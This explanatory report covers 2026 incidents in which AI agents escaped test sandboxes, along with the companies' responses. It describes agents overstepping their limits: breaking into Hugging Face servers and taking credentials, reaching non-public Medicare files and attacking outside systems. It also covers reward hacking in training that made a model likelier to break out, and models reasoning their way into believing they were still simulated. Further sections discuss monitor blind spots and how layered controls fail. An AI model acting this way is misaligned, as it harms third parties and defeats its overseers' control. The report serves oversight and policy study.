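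| June | OpenAI | Passed: access controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files accessed, no patient records found | About three months | Wider review of agents' activity |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI | Passed: a sandbox that allowed only software installation | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; credentials, private code and limited data taken | 13 days | Locked the main model away, paused training, rebuilt its isolation |
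| By August | Meta | Missing: an outside tester left the internet on | Changes to another company's internal systems | – | Confirmed a press report |
| 2026 | Google | Missing: a test had internet access by mistake | Unauthorised access to a real system | – | Traced the incident to the test's settings |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Passed: training on a stored copy of the web | Questions sent to a public chatbot | Under a week | Ended the run, paused its most capable models for 11 days |

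The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found in the Medicare case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the June access, according to Sözcü's Turkish news report *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*.

The 13 days for Hugging Face make OpenAI look quicker than it was. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Agents in an unrelated research task had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create files on the site on 26 May, but OpenAI did not publish this until three months later, in its technical report.

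The table also leaves out many smaller cases. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data to find the rest, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face case the worst.

Sözcü reported that agents had taken 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and put them on outside hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them. OpenAI couldn't warn the users individually because, to protect their privacy, it had removed the information that connected the images to their accounts.

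The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits by OpenAI agents, none visible to readers, and a failed attempt to break into a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that agents sent Wikimedia's sites millions of automated requests, possibly causing an outage in May. A cap on the number of requests might have prevented the outage, but a list of approved addresses wouldn't have, because Wikimedia welcomes automated requests in ordinary numbers.

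### When the limit was missing

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI, whose agents got around restrictions, from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which blamed misconfigured tests. If someone forgot to disconnect a test from the network, the developer needs better checks before the test starts. Those checks would not catch an agent that found an unknown flaw in a properly configured sandbox. That case requires more layers of protection and a way to stop the agent quickly.

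The division between the companies is not entirely clear-cut. OpenAI conceded that in some of its cases the models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". A missing limit also explains only how a model reached the internet, not why it attacked something there. Meta's model did get past a limit when it exploited a flaw in another company's service, but that limit was the other company's, not Meta's.

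Anthropic attributes the incidents it disclosed in July partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models had been told that their environment was simulated. When they found evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. Anthropic told the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

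The test designers had made that mistake easier by telling Claude that it had no internet access when it did, and by giving one invented target the same name as a real website. Anthropic now advises testers to write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

### Warnings before the July break-in

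OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the routes it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

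Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says this was partly because the managers who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the earlier messages were. Its retrospective tests suggest that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved those monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they might do worse on one that looks different.

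Outside reviewers didn't examine most of the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to review only events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is an independent account of how the agents behaved during the break-in, but the public relies mainly on OpenAI for information about the company's conduct in May and June.

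The choice of test also contributed. ExploitGym, the hacking test involved, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says some of these may have no known solution. The 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An isolated agent with an impossible task can only give up or look beyond its limits, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution before they start.

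### The British test of 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because an agent that has gone beyond its task once may do so several times in a row.

With only 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The Chinese news report of nine such cases in 43 experiments with Mythos 5 probably describes part of the same testing. If so, Mythos 5 accounts for most of the affected runs, at a rate of about 21%, and the 8% figure averages very different models or tasks.

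The conditions were also far from ordinary use. Anthropic says the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its safeguards against hacking. The agents were doing security tests, which reward persistence and inventive ways around obstacles. A customer who asks a public model to plan a holiday is giving it a different kind of task, with the safeguards on.

After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the British rate of 8% fell as much, which nobody has shown, it would become about one run in 1,200. That would be reassuring for a single customer, but an agent used a million times a day on similar tasks would still overstep about 800 times a day.

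The British result shows that a capable model with an open connection and no safeguards will sometimes attack things nobody told it to attack, even when experienced testers are running it. Companies that run many such tests should expect this, because a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 runs.

### Pauses and new requirements

OpenAI had already restricted one of its own agents before the Hugging Face disclosure. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because staff had seen failures that tests before deployment had missed. Persistence makes such a model useful, but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

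After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and then paused some of its training in August. It also rebuilt the limits around its research and now requires high-risk code to run on isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI wants the outer controls to hold even if an agent takes over everything inside them.

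A second layer of network controls helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each layer lets one attempt in 1,000 through and the failures are independent, one attempt in a million gets past both. If both layers run on the same flawed software, an agent that finds the flaw may get past both at once, and the real rate stays close to one in 1,000.

OpenAI had monitors read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning whenever the model used tools. By late August, OpenAI also required this monitoring, in training and testing, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

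Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own hacking tests. Before that, it had relied mainly on the settings of the test environment, with few other safeguards if someone got the settings wrong. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to have each model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection, before a test begins.

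Anthropic then searched the records of its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach something outside, though models had exploited several misconfigured settings. By its 31 August post, both kinds of test were running again under the new rules.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks and resumed most of it with a similar classifier. It says it modified the classifier for training because a model that loses rewards whenever it is caught may learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the behaviour. At the end of August, some training environments were still awaiting human review.

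An Anthropic experiment suggests that network limits address only part of the problem. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Cheating in training can therefore make a model more likely to cross limits, although Anthropic says it isn't the only cause. The public models' results also call for some caution, since Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of faults as severe as those in the July disclosures.

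### Safety cases and the run of 20 September

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to industries where failures can kill people. A developer using one before a large training run has to state why it believes the run is safe, which gives others a list of assumptions to check.

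OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

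The automatic shutdown then failed. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and it continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule from August applied, they took five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI had spent much of the summer improving detection, but alerts are of little use unless someone has the authority and the means to act on them.

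The agent caused little harm when it sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to identify a blogger for a search exercise. But OpenAI permanently abandoned that model's training and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also noted that its reward system had already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the penalty had not been enough to prevent it.

A safety case depends on the people who write and approve it, and OpenAI did both. An outside reviewer might have asked what would happen if the shutdown failed, or might have missed it too. But because the case was written down, it was clear afterwards which assumption had been wrong, and this led directly to OpenAI's decision to stop all similar work.

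OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems and said the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing.

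That narrow claim leaves room for routes that are difficult to exploit, and for easy ones that the monitors would notice, perhaps after the damage. It also depends on the monitors seeing what the agents do. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a fault that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

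The exercise was still worthwhile, including for people outside the company. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Its maintainers had corrected the code in February without realising that the flaw was a security risk, and they released the corrected version only after OpenAI told them.

### Who answers for an agent's actions?

Laws against hacking assume a human intruder. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. A court can't convict an AI agent, and its developer can say that it neither intended nor knew about the access. That defence seems strongest for a first incident. It gets weaker once staff have seen agents reach the internet without permission and let the tests continue, although carelessness still doesn't count as intent.

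Civil claims look more promising, since negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. LASST, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safe technology, argues that the company can't avoid responsibility by pointing to its agents' autonomy. It cites a California law that, in Infostart's account, makes technology companies responsible when their autonomous systems gain unauthorised access to other people's data or networks. LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from developing or running agents that can enter others' systems without permission.

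Taken literally, that order would be almost impossible to obey, because a developer can't prove that a capable agent would never find a way in. An order requiring particular precautions would be easier to enforce. The other suit, which Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks something closer to this. Uthmeier wants a temporary ban on developing new models without safety limits that an outside party has approved. He alleges that AI systems have made tens of thousands of attempts to get around limits or alter their own instructions and oversight. OpenAI rejects the blame and points out that it slowed some development and withheld a model that didn't meet its safety requirements.

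Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Australian inquiry into the Medicare case is narrower, and because the government controls the affected portal, it doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's records.

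Most victims depend on the developer to discover these incidents. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and only then found three incidents going back to April. Casar's letter objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would have caught them. If OpenAI had not disclosed its failure, the incidents might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

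Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported cases of agents doing harm that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first harmful act to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true delay is probably longer, because the collection excludes incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

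Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that public records of software flaws offer a useful pattern for such reports. Those records number each flaw and describe it in a standard way. OpenAI adopted its own disclosure principles on 16 September and promised to be open about incidents even before it knows how serious they are. A common format would let outsiders compare OpenAI's reports with those of other developers, but developers would still decide when to file them.

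### Identifying agents online

Researchers have proposed that agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. An agent's requests could carry a digital signature naming the company responsible for the agent, and the website could check the signature before answering. The website could then admit the agent, limit how many requests it makes, or complain to the company.

Signed requests would have let Wikimedia recognise OpenAI's traffic at once and slow it down before it threatened the service. By 2025, automated programs already produced 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, and the foundation had to investigate before it could tell which activity came from OpenAI's agents.

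Signatures would be less effective against an agent that has already escaped its limits. A developer could add them automatically where traffic leaves its network, so that the agent couldn't leave them off. But an agent that finds another way out avoids the signature, and one using a stranger's account appears to be that stranger. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, though they would still have to distinguish it from human traffic, and they would shut out small developers and researchers without a recognised signature.

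A signature also shouldn't reveal more than a website needs. If it identified the agent's user as well as the responsible company, every site could build a record of what that person's agents had looked up. Naming only the company avoids most of this tracking. If the company keeps good enough records, it can still identify the user and disclose who it was when there is a lawful reason.
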